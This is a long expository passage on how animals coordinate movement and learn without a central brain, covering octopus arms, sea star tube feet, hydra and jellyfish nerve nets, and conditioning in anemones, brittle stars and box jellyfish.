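Nesher and colleagues tested whether a chemical was responsible by coating dishes with gel containing octopus-skin extract. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why don't octopuses tie themselves in knots?* reports that severed arms gripped these dishes with a tenth of the force they used on plain gel and a twentieth of the force they used on gel with fish-skin extract. The plain-gel result shows that the coating wasn't just too slippery to grip, and the fish-skin result shows that the suckers don't avoid skin in general. The researchers had not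 identified the chemical.

Unlike severed arms, intact octopuses did use their suckers to grab octopus skin. They grabbed another octopus's severed arm 95% of the time, but their own severed arms less than 40% of the time. They treated other octopuses' arms as food in 72% of cases and their own in less than 28%. Nesher and colleagues infer that the brain can override the mechanism that stops suckers from attaching to octopus skin. Intact animals also distinguished their own skin from another octopus's, whereas severed arms grabbed neither. The brain may be needed to tell them apart, or the suckers may detect the difference but need the brain to act on it.

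This is a good example of layered control. A simple local rule prevents tangles without the brain having to track eight arms, and the brain can suspend the rule when there is food.

### How suckers recruit their neighbours

When a sucker touches an object, the neighbouring suckers and the surrounding muscle bend towards it. If those suckers also touch the object, they recruit their neighbours, and the response spreads along the arm. This sucker recruitment still happens in severed arms. An arm that brushes against a shrimp can therefore bring more and more suckers into contact with it without any instruction about what shape to take.

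*Reverse Engineering the Octopus Arm* (Sivitilli, 2023) compares the surface an octopus's arm touches to a skeleton. When a person's brain commands an arm to bend, the skeleton determines where it can do so. In an octopus, the surroundings determine where, because recruitment fits the arm to whatever it is touching. The same process can lead an arm round corners and into crevices that the octopus can't see into.

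*Excitatory and Inhibitory Pathways in the Arm of Octopus* located some of the circuits using fine electrodes and small cuts in severed arms. Stimulating the lower part of the nerve cord affected many suckers, sometimes all at once and sometimes one after another. The simultaneous responses imply fibres that run directly along the arm, and the sequential ones imply signals that pass through a series of synapses. Cutting the nerves leaving the cord abolished the sucker reflexes. Although each sucker has its own ganglion, these reflexes depend on the cord, so control in the arm is less finely divided than the anatomy might suggest.

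Nair, Barocas and colleagues found in *Chemosensory and Mechanosensory Mediation of Inter-sucker Coordination in Octopus bimaculoides* that stimulating a sucker, either mechanically or chemically, also made its neighbours respond. This response weakened with distance and increased with heavier loads. Biologists don't know what happens when two objects compete for the same suckers. *Lessons for Robotics* proposes a hypothetical mechanism in which suckers inhibit one another in proportion to how strongly each is stimulated, so the stronger stimulus prevails.

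In octopuses whose arms have no working connection to the brain, touching one arm makes the nearest arm turn towards the touched spot. The signal probably travels through a ring of nerve tissue that joins the bases of the arms. Cutting an arm's connection to this ring affects how well the arm coordinates with the others when the octopus crawls.

### Jellyfish, insects and spinal cords

In the 1870s, Romanes cut away the rhopalia on the edge of a moon jellyfish's bell. The bell usually stopped beating when he removed all of them, but kept beating if he left one. He also cut the bell into a long spiral strip with a single rhopalium at one end, and contractions that began there still travelled along the strip. One rhopalium can therefore drive the swimming beat, and the rest of the bell can pass it on by whatever route the cuts leave open. Comparing animals with one rhopalium and none also showed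 that the bell usually needs at least one. The experiments on severed octopus arms lack a comparison like this, so they can't show whether the arm's circuits are necessary.

Headless cockroaches and locusts can walk and right themselves when turned over, as Horridge (1962) noted in *Learning of Leg Position by Headless Insects*. Even a thorax without a head or abdomen can produce rudimentary walking and wing flapping, although *Insect nervous system* notes that complete patterns of behaviour generally don't appear without the brain.

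Horridge reasoned that if detailed information about a leg's position stays in the nearby ganglion, lasting changes in posture might have to be made there too. He tested this in *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects*. He hung up headless insects in pairs and repeatedly shocked the first insect's leg whenever its foot dropped below a certain height. The second insect received the same shocks at the same moments, wherever its own foot was. Over about half an hour, the first insect held its leg up for longer and longer and received fewer shocks.

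After 40 to 45 minutes, Horridge rewired the pair so that each insect's shocks depended on its own leg. The insects that had been able to connect the shocks with their leg position now received fewer shocks than their partners, especially at the start. The same happened when he trained one leg and tested a leg on a different segment. He concluded that the ganglia could associate a leg position with a punishment without a brain.

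Reep (1978), in *Neuronal Pathways Involved in Transfer of Information Related to Leg Position Learning*, describes later reports of the same result in just one ganglion, with the nerve cord cut on both sides of it. Reep also trained a cockroach's front leg and tested the middle leg. The training carried over if at least one of the two nerve bundles between the legs' ganglia was intact, but not if both had been cut beforehand.

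The claim that headless insects remember what they learned is less secure. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, showed that the result depends heavily on where the leg starts. Raising the required height by 3 mm increased the time trained cockroaches spent with the leg in the shock zone from 7 to 25 seconds per minute. After training, the leg sank back slowly, so a cockroach tested soon afterwards began with its leg partly raised and had an easier task. In an experiment with 240 cockroaches, half trained and half controls, these differences in leg position were enough to explain the apparent memory. When Willner trained cockroaches to lower a leg instead, he found no sign that they remembered it 15 minutes later.

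The paired design could also produce a gap between the groups without any learning, because insects differ randomly in how strongly they react to shock. When the trained insect lifts its leg, the shocks stop for both insects, but when its partner does so, nothing changes. Willner did find one effect that he thought might be real memory. For up to an hour after receiving shocks unrelated to their leg position, cockroaches were worse at learning to lift the leg.

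Willner's explanation works less well for training that carries over to another leg, because a slow return of the trained leg would not by itself raise a different one. These experiments suggest that ganglia without a brain can change a leg's posture in response to shocks, but leave it uncertain how much the ganglia remember.

ScienceAlert describes a more recent version of the design, in which researchers used mice whose hind legs had lost contact with the brain. One mouse received mild shocks when its leg drooped, and the other received them at random times. The first learned to pull its legs up. A day later, the researchers swapped the two mice's roles to check that the change had lasted. A day is much longer than the few minutes at issue in Willner's experiments, and the result suggests that a spinal cord can store a simple lesson.

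The spinal cord can also produce stepping without the brain, but in Harnie and colleagues' cats it still received feedback from the legs. In 1970, Keir Pearson and John Iles recorded from headless cockroaches whose legs could not send signals back to the nerve cord. The motor neurons that raise and lower the leg still fired in alternating bursts. The cockroach's nerve cord can therefore generate a basic rhythm by itself, though normal walking also requires adjusting the timing and force of each step to the ground.

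### From a severed part to an intact animal

Severing an octopus's arm removes the brain's inhibition as well as its instructions. *Designing Brains for Pain* (Key and Brown, 2018) describes experiments by Altman in which severed octopus arms accepted a piece of sardine but rejected one soaked in quinine, a bitter chemical. When Altman removed only the upper part of the brain, leaving the lower part connected to the arms, the octopuses could no longer reject objects. They could still do so if the operation spared a group of lobes in the upper brain called the inferior frontal system. Key and Brown conclude that the lower brain inhibits the rejection reflex and the inferior frontal system promotes it.

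An arm connected to part of a brain could thus do less than an arm connected to no brain. It is therefore risky to treat a severed arm's behaviour as the arm's normal default, since part of its readiness to probe and recruit suckers may come from the loss of inhibition. *Lessons for Robotics* calls it "tempting" to regard exploration as the default because severed arms do these things so readily.

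A reflex in a severed arm doesn't show how often an intact octopus uses it. In *Octopus sucker-arm coordination in grasping and manipulation*, Grasso filmed four octopuses on the glass walls of their tanks. On average, only 18% of the visible suckers on an arm were attached at any moment. Grasso never saw all of them attached, even when the whole arm was still, and the pattern changed with what the animal was doing. If suckers stuck to whatever they touched, their use should depend only on contact. Something must therefore regulate the reflex, though the films can't show whether it is the brain or other circuits in the arm.

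The largest difference between a severed arm and a whole octopus is in the pursuit of goals. None of these experiments shows a severed arm pursuing a goal of the whole animal. Without the brain, an arm can still extend and recoil from a pinch, but it has no eyes to find a crab and no information about whether the octopus is hungry or another arm is already holding food.

Brain damage in octopuses supports the same conclusion. Key and Brown report that octopuses left with only the inferior frontal system of the upper brain could not walk or swim, and sat on the bottom of the tank with their arms in disarray. Their arms still had their own circuits and their connection to the lower brain, but these were not enough to coordinate movement. Octopuses that had lost only the inferior frontal system moved normally, but if an experimenter shocked them for taking an object, they swam away still gripping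 it. They could still escape and grip, but had lost the part of the brain that would have coordinated the two.

The best reply to these doubts is that the intact animal has the same circuits, and its brain has to work through them because its fibres don't reach the arm's muscles directly. The arm can make nearly the same movement in response to a simple stimulus, so the brain probably doesn't produce an ordinary reach in an entirely different way. The brain's signals could still adjust the movement during the reach, and a cutting experiment can't measure how much they adjust it.

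How much detail the brain supplies probably depends on the action. *Lessons for Robotics* suggests that the command for a reach includes the arm's horizontal and vertical angles, which the octopus can work out from what it sees. Recruiting suckers may need much less detail from the brain, because the suckers are already touching the object.

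## How intact animals without a brain coordinate movement

Studying intact animals avoids the injuries that make cutting experiments hard to interpret, but all the parts work at once, so it is harder to tell which ones produce a movement. Sea stars are a good test because they have so many parts to coordinate. The common sea star, *Asterias rubens*, walks on hundreds of tube feet and has a nerve ring and five radial nerve cords but no brain. In *Tube feet dynamics drive adaptation in sea star locomotion*, Deridoux, Heydari and colleagues (2026) asked whether a central pattern generator times the feet or the feet coordinate because they all push on the same body.

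### How a tube foot works

A tube foot has a hollow stem with a sticky disc at its tip, and a small muscular sac called an ampulla inside the body. A step begins when the ampulla squeezes fluid into the stem, which lengthens until the disc touches the ground. Glands in the disc secrete a protein glue, and other glands later release a substance that loosens it. Muscles in the stem bend the foot and, once the disc detaches, shorten it, pushing the fluid back into the ampulla.

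Pumping fluid into a balloon makes it fatter as well as longer. Po, Carrillo and colleagues (2022), in *Gearing in a hydrostatic skeleton*, describe how a tube foot avoids this. Stiff fibres wind around the stem in a helix, and because they hardly stretch, the stem can lengthen only by getting narrower. If θ is the angle between the fibres and the long axis of the stem, then

length ∝ cos θ, radius ∝ sin θ, volume ∝ sin²θ cos θ

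The volume is greatest when the fibre angle θ is 54.7°. A stem whose fibres start at 75° will be about 2.2 times as long and 15% thinner when they reach 54.7°, and will hold 60% more fluid.

The same team filmed young six-rayed sea stars, which have only 12 feet per arm. The feet used most of their force to support the body's weight, and those near the centre of the animal did most of the walking. Feet further out are more slender and better at reaching, and may mainly explore.

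### Counting the attached feet

Deridoux and colleagues shone light into the glass floor of an aquarium to distinguish feet touching it from feet hovering just above it, which look much alike from below. Light that meets the boundary between this glass and seawater at more than about 62° from the perpendicular reflects back into the glass. Where a foot's disc presses against the glass, some of the light escapes, and a camera under the tank records a bright spot.

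The sea stars crawled at an average of 0.98 mm per second, about as fast on slate as on glass. Fewer than 10% of their feet were attached at any moment. A foot that was stepping repeatedly spent an average of 18.6 seconds off the glass between contacts, and a typical contact lasted five seconds. If all the feet had stepped this way, about a fifth would have been attached at any moment, so many were probably not stepping at all.

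Faster animals kept each foot attached for less time, but neither the number nor the percentage of attached feet predicted speed. Deridoux and colleagues call this adhesion time "the principal determinant of crawling speed", which seems too strong. It accounted for only about 21% of the variation in speed, and speed could instead determine adhesion time. The body moves over an attached foot until the foot has to let go, and a slower body takes longer to reach that point. Anything that slows the animal will therefore also lengthen its contacts.

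The loading experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed the load themselves. They glued 3D-printed backpacks to five sea stars and added steel beads weighing 25% or 50% of the animal's body mass. Adhesion time rose from 4.3 seconds with an empty backpack to 5.9 seconds with the smaller load and 8.4 seconds with the larger one. The animals slowed down, and the percentage of attached feet rose only slightly. The load on the feet probably rose by more than 25% or 50%, because water supports much of a sea star's weight but little of the steel's.

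Six sea stars also walked upside down, hanging from a glass plate by their feet. They again moved more slowly and kept each foot attached for longer, but this time slightly fewer feet were attached. In Bathurst (2026), *No Brain, No Problem*, Eva Kanso, who led the modelling, contrasts this with a person doing a handstand, whose nervous system registers being upside down. She says a sea star has "no such collective recognition". The trials didn't test that claim, because they showed how the feet responded but not what the nerve ring was doing.

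### A rule for each foot

Heydari, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Sea star inspired crawling and bouncing*, developed the model that the 2026 team adapted. It represents the sea star from the side, as a rigid body on a row of feet. Each foot is a spring with a motor that can push or pull only along the foot's own length. The foot senses its length, *l*, and its angle from the vertical, θ, and follows a simple local rule:

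- If its disc is ahead of its base, it pulls.
- If its disc is behind its base, it pushes.
- If it stretches beyond a maximum length, it lets go, swings forward and reattaches.

Pulling on a point ahead and pushing on a point behind both move the body forward. No foot receives a signal about what any other foot is doing. They affect one another only through mechanical coupling, which two equations describe if we ignore the tilt of the body:

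*l* sin θ = *X* − (*x* + *d*)

*l* cos θ = *y*

Here *X* is the place where the disc is stuck, *x* is the position of the body's centre, *d* is the distance from that centre to the base of the foot, and *y* is the height of the body. While a foot is attached, *X* and *d* are fixed. If another foot pushes the body forward or upward, *x* or *y* changes, which changes the length and angle that every attached foot senses.

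Suppose a foot is 1 unit long when fully shortened and 2 when fully extended, and the body stays at a height of 1.5. A foot that has just stepped forward leans at 30°, which puts its disc 1.5 × tan 30° = 0.87 ahead of its base. It pulls until the body has moved forward by 0.87, then starts to push. It reaches its maximum length when the disc is √(2² − 1.5²) = 1.32 behind the base, and lets go. The body has moved 2.19 during this contact. The model has no clock, so how long the contact lasts depends on how fast all the feet together move the body.

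Deridoux and colleagues simulated 100 feet, randomising the time before each foot reattached and the size of its next step. When they made the simulated animal heavier, it slowed down and its feet spent a larger share of the time attached, as in the experiment. However, they also increased the length at which a foot lets go. In the example above, increasing this length from 2 to 2.2 would let the body move 13% further during each contact, even with no extra weight. Real feet may well stretch further under load, but part of the model's result follows from this assumption.

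The upside-down simulations are a fairer test because the researchers changed only the direction of gravity. The simulated animal again slowed down, and its feet stayed attached longer during each contact. But in the model, a detached foot stays detached for the same average time in both positions, so longer contacts must mean that more feet are attached at once. The real animals had longer contacts but slightly fewer feet attached, a combination the model can't reproduce.

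In the model, local rules and mechanical coupling are enough to produce steady crawling that responds to load in roughly the right way. This doesn't show that real sea stars work the same way, because the modellers assumed local control from the start. The paper says that the feet adjust "without any central coordination", but the team filmed feet and did not record from nerves. They also didn't compare their model with one in which the nerve ring helps to time the steps, which might have fitted just as well.

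### From crawling to bouncing

Escaping sea stars often switch to a faster gait, in which the body bounces up and down and tens of feet push together. Heydari and colleagues found that this gait could arise without a central rhythm. They simulated ten feet starting at random angles, and when they raised the maximum force of each foot from 1 to 1.35 and changed nothing else, the crawl turned into a bounce.

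They measured coordination as *p* = 2/*N*, where *N* is the number of groups of feet with nearly the same angle. In the crawl, *p* stayed around 0.3, which corresponds to six or seven groups. In the bounce, it rose to 1, meaning the feet had formed two groups that took turns. Feet in the same group were not necessarily neighbours. *How Does a Sea Star Bounce?* (Shah, 2020) compares the process to metronomes on a shared surface that start out of step and gradually synchronise because each one slightly shakes the others.

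The simulated sea star could crawl over wavy ground and up stairs with no change to its rules. It usually kept moving when its feet differed in strength, though it failed more often as the differences grew. The bounce was less robust and broke down into something like a crawl when the random variation exceeded about 10–15%. Bouncing also used more power per unit of distance, which may be why sea stars save it for emergencies. Heydari and colleagues note that the feet of a real bouncing sea star usually form three groups, whereas their model produced two.

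*Cooperative transport in sea star locomotion* (2024) later tested the idea on the chocolate chip sea star, *Protoreaster nodosus*. It found that when bouncing animals carried extra weight, more of their feet joined the synchronised push. The same happened in a mathematical model without a central controller. The researchers think the body's up-and-down movement brings the extra feet into the push.

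The two gaits therefore seem to deal with weight differently. Smithsonian magazine's *Sea Stars Can Lose an Arm and Soldier On* reports that no extra feet engage during crawling. Deridoux and colleagues measured a small increase in the number of feet engaged, but a much larger increase in how long each foot stayed in contact.

The 2024 team also built a robotic sea star whose motors had purely decentralised control. It too used more of its motors when it carried a heavier load. Unlike a simulation, the robot had to cope with real friction and imperfect parts, so it shows that the mechanism works outside a computer. Smithsonian magazine describes the group's robots as rudimentary versions that use wheels and motors, so they reproduce the coupling through a shared body but not the hydraulics of a tube foot.

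Matthew McHenry, who led the biological side of the work, says in UC Irvine's *Breakthrough Study Unveils Sea Star Secrets* (2024) that control emerges from "the limbs making their own decisions". The models and the robot make that plausible for the timing and force of each step, but not for the choice of where to go.

### The part of the nerve ring

In the sea star model of Heydari and colleagues, each foot receives one instruction from elsewhere, the direction in which to step. The simulated animal can move only along a line, so the instruction is either "forwards" or "backwards". In the notation for layered control, *a*ᵢ = πᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *g*), the observation *o*ᵢ is the foot's own length and angle, and the goal *g* is the direction. Heydari and colleagues attribute the instruction to the nerve ring and the radial cords.

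Deridoux and colleagues describe their version as fully decentralised, but its feet also step in the animal's direction of travel, and the model doesn't explain how that direction is chosen. They acknowledge that centralised coordination of stepping direction "appears necessary for efficient locomotion". Kanso's description in Bathurst's article, "hierarchical and distributed", seems more accurate.

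The way a sea star's feet move shows that they need a shared direction. In *The neuromechanics of locomotion in sea stars (Protoreaster nodosus)*, Po, Heydari and colleagues tracked the feet of walking animals and found that they pushed opposite to the direction of travel, with no significant difference between arms. A foot in the leading arm therefore pushes towards the centre of the animal, while a foot in a trailing arm pushes towards that arm's tip. If the sea star reverses, both feet have to push the other way. A fixed rule such as "push towards the centre" would make the arms push against each other.

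Direction could still come from mechanics, if the feet that happened to push hardest pulled the rest the same way. *Directional control in sea star locomotion with respect to light* (2025) describes a test of this on six chocolate chip sea stars. With a light on, the animals moved quickly and fairly straight. In the dark they crawled slowly along winding paths in random directions. The researchers then turned them upside down in the water so that their feet had nothing to push against, which removed the mechanical coupling through the ground. With the light on, feet all over the body still made their power strokes in similar directions, but in the dark the directions varied.

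The researchers conclude that the nervous system guides the feet in the light, while in the dark the body's movement emerges from the feet's combined pushing. This is the best evidence that the nervous system plays an active part in sea star walking, but it doesn't quite establish that the nerve ring directs the feet. Tube feet can respond to stimuli without signals from the rest of the nervous system, so each foot, or each arm, might have detected the direction of the light for itself. Shading some of the arms, or cutting the ring and repeating the test, would help distinguish these explanations.

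If the ring does set the direction, it need not contain a fixed command centre, because any arm of a sea star can lead. *Echinoderms Have Bilateral Tendencies* found that sea stars generally crawled with two arms in front and one behind. Shah describes the signal as coming from a "dominant arm", and said in 2020 that Kanso's group had yet to work out how the command arises or what happens when stimuli compete. Brittle stars, which move mainly with their arms, have a similar problem. In *Flexible Coordination of Flexible Limbs*, the arm pointing in the direction of travel becomes the centre limb, the two arms beside it row the animal forward, and the other two contribute little. Each arm's role therefore depends on which arm is pointing ahead, so the arms need some way to share that information.

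### Separate networks in one nerve net

None of these sea star studies recorded neural activity, which is easier to do in hydra because it is small and transparent. In *Non-overlapping Neural Networks in Hydra vulgaris*, Dupre and Yuste (2017) engineered hydras whose neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside the cell, as it does when the neuron fires. This let them film the activity of nearly every neuron while the animal moved.

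Hydra has three main networks of neurons, each extending through the whole body. One fired when the animal contracted lengthwise, another when it stretched out in response to light, and the third when it narrowed. A fourth network, near the mouth, was active when the hydra nodded. No neuron belonged to more than one network.

A net can be divided like this without a centre because neighbouring neurons don't have to be connected. If neurons mostly excite others in their own group, a signal can travel the length of the body through one group while the neurons in between stay quiet. Each group can therefore coordinate one kind of movement across the whole body without needing a single place to direct it.

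Recordings of neural activity show which neurons fire together, but not whether they cause movement. Yamamoto and Yuste (2023) tested whether one network does in *Peptide-driven control of somersaulting in Hydra vulgaris*. Hydras sometimes travel by bending over, gripping the surface with their tentacles and flipping their base over their head. The network associated with stretching became more active before a somersault. Killing its neurons made somersaults rarer, and activating them with a laser triggered somersaults. The neurons also make a small signalling molecule that could induce somersaults by itself. The network therefore helps cause somersaults, but a map of its synapses would miss part of how it does so, because chemicals can also spread between cells.

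The networks must also influence one another, since a hydra can't usefully stretch and contract at once. Yamamoto and Yuste propose that a somersault begins when activity reaches a threshold, and that groups of neurons then inhibit one another so the stages happen in order. This would let a hydra choose between actions without a brain, but it is still a model of the circuit, not a recording.

### How a jellyfish passes food to its mouth

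When a tentacle of the jellyfish *Clytia* catches a shrimp, the nearest part of the bell's edge folds inwards and carries the food towards the mouth, which hangs from the middle of the bell. In *A genetically tractable jellyfish model for systems and evolutionary neuroscience*, Weissbourd and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of glowing protein to film the neurons involved. These neurons form what looks like a continuous, diffuse net across the underside of the bell, but they fired together in wedges, like slices of a pizza. Killing this type of neuron disrupted the folding, which shows that the neurons help to cause it.

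Hydra's networks overlap in space, and each produces a different movement. In the jellyfish *Clytia*, wedges of the nerve net lie side by side and produce the same movement in different directions. A continuous net could form these wedges if signals passed more readily between the edge and the middle of the bell than around it. The position of the shrimp would then determine which wedge fired, so the jellyfish would not need a central map of where its food was.

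A jellyfish needs less coordination to pass food to its mouth than a sea star needs to walk. The jellyfish can fold one side of its bell while the rest does nothing, but the sea star has to move all its arms in the same direction. Swimming is more like walking, because the jellyfish's whole bell has to contract together. Romanes's cuts showed that in the moon jellyfish, one rhopalium can set the beat for the entire bell.

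## Whether animals without a brain learn, and what the octopus brain adds

A hydra can somersault and a jellyfish can pass food to its mouth without a brain, but both movements could be fixed from birth. To learn, an animal must change what it does because of experience and store that change somewhere in its body. *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*, an article in The Transmitter, quotes the biologist Chris Reid as saying that researchers long thought the more advanced kinds of learning needed a complex nervous system. In 2021, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* still reported that attempts to find these kinds of learning in jellyfish, sea anemones and their relatives had mostly failed.

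### Habituation, sensitisation and association

In habituation, the simplest kind of learning, an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. In sensitisation it responds more, often after something harmful has happened to it. Associative learning, unlike these two, requires the animal to connect two events. In classical conditioning, it learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. In operant conditioning, it learns what follows from its own actions.

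Sensitisation is easy to mistake for associative learning. Suppose an experimenter shocks an animal whenever a light comes on, and the animal later flinches at the light alone. It may have learned that the light predicts a shock, or the shocks may have sensitised it, making it flinch at everything. To tell which, the experimenter gives a control group the same lights and shocks, but separately. If that group flinches at the light just as much, the pairing made no difference.

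In *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023) used this control on the starlet sea anemone, a small relative of jellyfish with a diffuse nerve net and no eyes. A brief 6-volt shock near the mouth makes the anemone pull in its mouth and tentacles. The team gave the anemones 20 shocks over 50 minutes, each together with a white light. Ten minutes later they turned on the light without a shock and filmed the animals, then scored the videos without knowing which group each animal belonged to.

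Each group had 36 animals. After training with the light and shock together, 72% retracted at the light, compared with 30% of those that had received the two separately. The figure was 11% after training with the light alone and 8% after shocks alone. Before any training, 19% retracted at the light.

The 30% in the unpaired group suggests that lights and shocks may have made the anemones jumpier even without pairing. But the paired group received the same lights and shocks, so jumpiness doesn't explain why more than twice as many of its animals retracted. An unpaired group can also exaggerate the effect of pairing if its animals learn that the light means no shock is coming. The unpaired anemones showed no sign of this, since they retracted more often than untrained ones.

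Botton-Amiot and colleagues then measured another 166 animals with tracking software. In the paired group, 49% shortened by more than a tenth of their body length, compared with 24% in the unpaired group. The typical response was weak, with a median shortening of 8.3% in the paired group and 3.6% in the unpaired group.

Two earlier studies had found partial evidence of conditioning in anemones, but according to Botton-Amiot and colleagues, nobody had replicated them. The 2023 result appeared in both sets of experiments, but the same laboratory ran them all. The test came after a wait of only ten minutes, so the result doesn't show how long an anemone remembers.

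### Brittle stars that come out in the dark

Notar, Go and Johnsen (2023), in *Learning without a brain*, trained 16 brittle stars with food. The animals spent most of their time hiding behind their tank filters and came out to eat. Eight received shrimp during a 30-minute period of darkness. The other eight received the same amount of shrimp and had an equally long dark period, but ate many hours after it, with the lights on. Notar varied the feeding times, so the animals couldn't rely on the time of day, according to The Transmitter.

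After about two weeks, the brittle stars fed in the dark began to come out when the lights dimmed, before any food arrived. In dark periods without food, they emerged 109 times, compared with 22 for the control group. These totals count the same eight animals repeatedly, so a few bold individuals could account for much of the difference. But boldness doesn't explain why the trained animals had stayed hidden in the dark before training.

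Duke University's *Brittle Stars Can Learn Just Fine* (2023) reports that trained brittle stars still responded after a 13-day break from training. Notar and colleagues, who did the study, don't yet know how brittle stars learn, or whether learning changes the nerve ring, the nerve cords or both.

### A jellyfish that learns from collisions

The Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*, is about a centimetre across and hunts tiny crustaceans among mangrove roots. Hitting a root can damage its bell. The jellyfish judges a root's distance by how dark the root looks against the water. In murky water even a nearby root looks faint, and the murkiness changes from day to day, so a jellyfish that could adjust its judgement would have fewer collisions.

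In 2023, Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues tested whether jellyfish, which have no brain, can learn. According to Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn*, they put 12 jellyfish in a round tank with faint grey and white stripes around the wall. At first the animals swam into the wall, as if the stripes were distant roots. Over about seven minutes, collisions fell from 1.8 to 0.78 per minute, and the average distance from the wall rose from 2.5 to 3.6 cm.

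The jellyfish got better at avoiding the wall only when they both saw stripes and hit the wall, and they needed only three to five bumps. Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn't Even Require a Brain* describes two comparisons that show this. Jellyfish in a plain grey tank kept hitting the wall throughout, while those surrounded by black and white stripes never hit it and didn't change their behaviour. These results count against the possibility that the jellyfish simply tired, or that the collisions made them more cautious about everything.

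In the commentary *Associative learning* (2023), Ken Cheng treated this as the first convincing case of operant conditioning in the group that includes jellyfish and anemones. Other scientists wanted more evidence. Björn Brembs pointed to the small number of animals and their variable performance. Catharine Rankin asked for a test of extinction, to see whether the jellyfish would stop avoiding the stripes if they no longer bumped into anything. Christie Sahley wanted to know how long the memory lasts.

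The team also looked for where the learning happens. A box jellyfish has four rhopalia, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. The researchers cut some off and placed them in front of a screen that showed pale grey bars, using a weak electrical pulse to imitate a collision. The rhopalia did not respond to the bars at first, but after training they produced the signals that accompany an evasive turn in a whole animal. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that five training sessions were enough, and that the response did not increase when the bars and pulses were not paired.

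A rhopalium can therefore learn by itself, though it learned something simpler than the whole jellyfish did. This was classical conditioning, because the pulses came whatever the rhopalium did, whereas a jellyfish in the tank could prevent a collision by turning away.

### Whether a rhopalium counts as a centre

The University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) describes the rhopalia as "four parallel brain-like structures". Each rhopalium has about a thousand nerve cells, so the four have about 4,000, and there are more neurons elsewhere in the body. The article counts only one rhopalium when it says that the jellyfish learns with a mere thousand nerve cells.

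The label "brain-like" reasonably describes what a rhopalium does. This dense cluster of neurons combines input from several eyes with signals of a collision, and its output affects how the animal swims. But no rhopalium controls the others. According to *Setting the Pace*, a study of box jellyfish swimming, each quarter of the body has one rhopalium, and a ring nerve and nerve nets carry signals between them.

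Steering seems to depend on more than one rhopalium. *Velarium control and visual steering in box jellyfish* studied how the animals turn by shaping the opening of the bell. Jellyfish with three rhopalia still responded to the direction of a visual pattern, but those with only one did not. So although a single rhopalium can learn that a faint bar is close, it may not be able to turn the jellyfish the right way.

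Box jellyfish are good evidence that learning doesn't need a single brain, but weaker evidence that a diffuse net can learn, because their learning happens in a cluster of neurons, as it may in the ganglia of Horridge's headless insects. The sea anemone is a better example of learning in a net. Botton-Amiot thinks learning is probably widespread among cnidarians, since anemones and box jellyfish are so different. Their common ancestor may have been able to learn, or the ability may have evolved more than once. Comparing the chemistry of learning in the two animals would help to decide between these explanations.

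Botton-Amiot also asks what happens to the memory if a jellyfish loses a rhopalium. Experimenters could investigate this by covering two of the rhopalia while the jellyfish learned to avoid the stripes, then testing those two in front of the screen. If they responded to the faint bars, the rhopalia must share what they learn. Experimenters have already tried something similar with octopus arms.

### Guiding one octopus arm

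An octopus has a brain and can learn, but its brain may not track where its arms are. The zoologist Martin Wells argued that tracking one arm among so many sensory signals would take an exceptional computing mechanism, and he saw no evidence that octopuses had one. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* notes that Wells's octopuses couldn't learn to tell objects apart by weight, which suggests that information about load stays in the arm.

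*Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues, 2011) describes a maze in which an octopus had to push one arm up a tube and into whichever of three compartments had a visual mark. The route took the arm out of the water, so the octopus couldn't follow a chemical trail to the food. According to NeuroDojo's *hand hand hand hand hand hand hand hand* (2011), a blog post about the experiment, six of the seven octopuses learned the task, though none in fewer than 60 trials. When the researchers blacked out the maze, trained octopuses did no better than chance.

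The octopus had to find the mark with its eyes and reach it with its arm, so information must have passed from the eyes through the brain to the arm. It is less clear that the brain needed feedback about the arm's movement. The brain might have aimed the arm once and made no corrections, or the octopus might have watched its arm move. NeuroDojo suggests moving the food after the reach has begun, to see whether the octopus corrects its aim.

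In the team's later mazes, the octopus could not see its arm. Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement*, used an opaque Y-shaped tube wide enough for only one arm. Their *Protocol for controlled behavioral testing of octopuses* (2022) explains that they put shrimp at both ends of the Y so that the animals could not find the food by smell, and blocked the shrimp on the wrong side with a net.

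In one version, the correct branch was always on the left for some octopuses and always on the right for others. Five of six learned this, and *Understanding the alien. Motor control and sensory processing in a boneless body* (2015), a conference abstract, reports that they took fewer than 90 trials. They used fast, straight movements. In the other version, one branch was grooved and the other was smooth. The correct texture stayed the same for each octopus, but its position changed from trial to trial. Five of six other octopuses learned this task. They moved more slowly, feeling the surface before they continued or switched to the other branch.

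The researchers counted an octopus as having learned the texture maze task once it made at least eight correct choices out of ten in one session. This standard is fairly lenient, because an octopus that guessed would meet it in about 5.5% of sessions and would have a 43% chance of meeting it at least once in ten sessions. The researchers therefore also compared the animals' choices with their earlier ones. The octopuses used straight and searching movements about equally at first but mostly searching movements by the end, which is further evidence of learning.

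Success in the maze with a fixed correct side doesn't quite prove that the brain receives information about the arm's position, because an octopus could remember which command led to food without sensing where its arm went. That strategy fails in the texture maze, where only the arm inside the tube could detect which branch was correct.

*Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), reports that octopuses that had learned either maze could also solve it with arms they hadn't used before. What one arm had learned must have become available to the others. This is the best evidence that a trained arm didn't make the choice by itself.

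Gutnick concludes that the learning takes place in the brain. This is likely, since *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* describes the brain as responsible for learning and memory. It isn't certain, because octopus arms are also connected by nerve cords that bypass the brain, and in headless cockroaches training one leg can affect another. Cutting the cords between the arms of a trained octopus, while leaving the arms connected to the brain, would test whether the learning depends on those cords.

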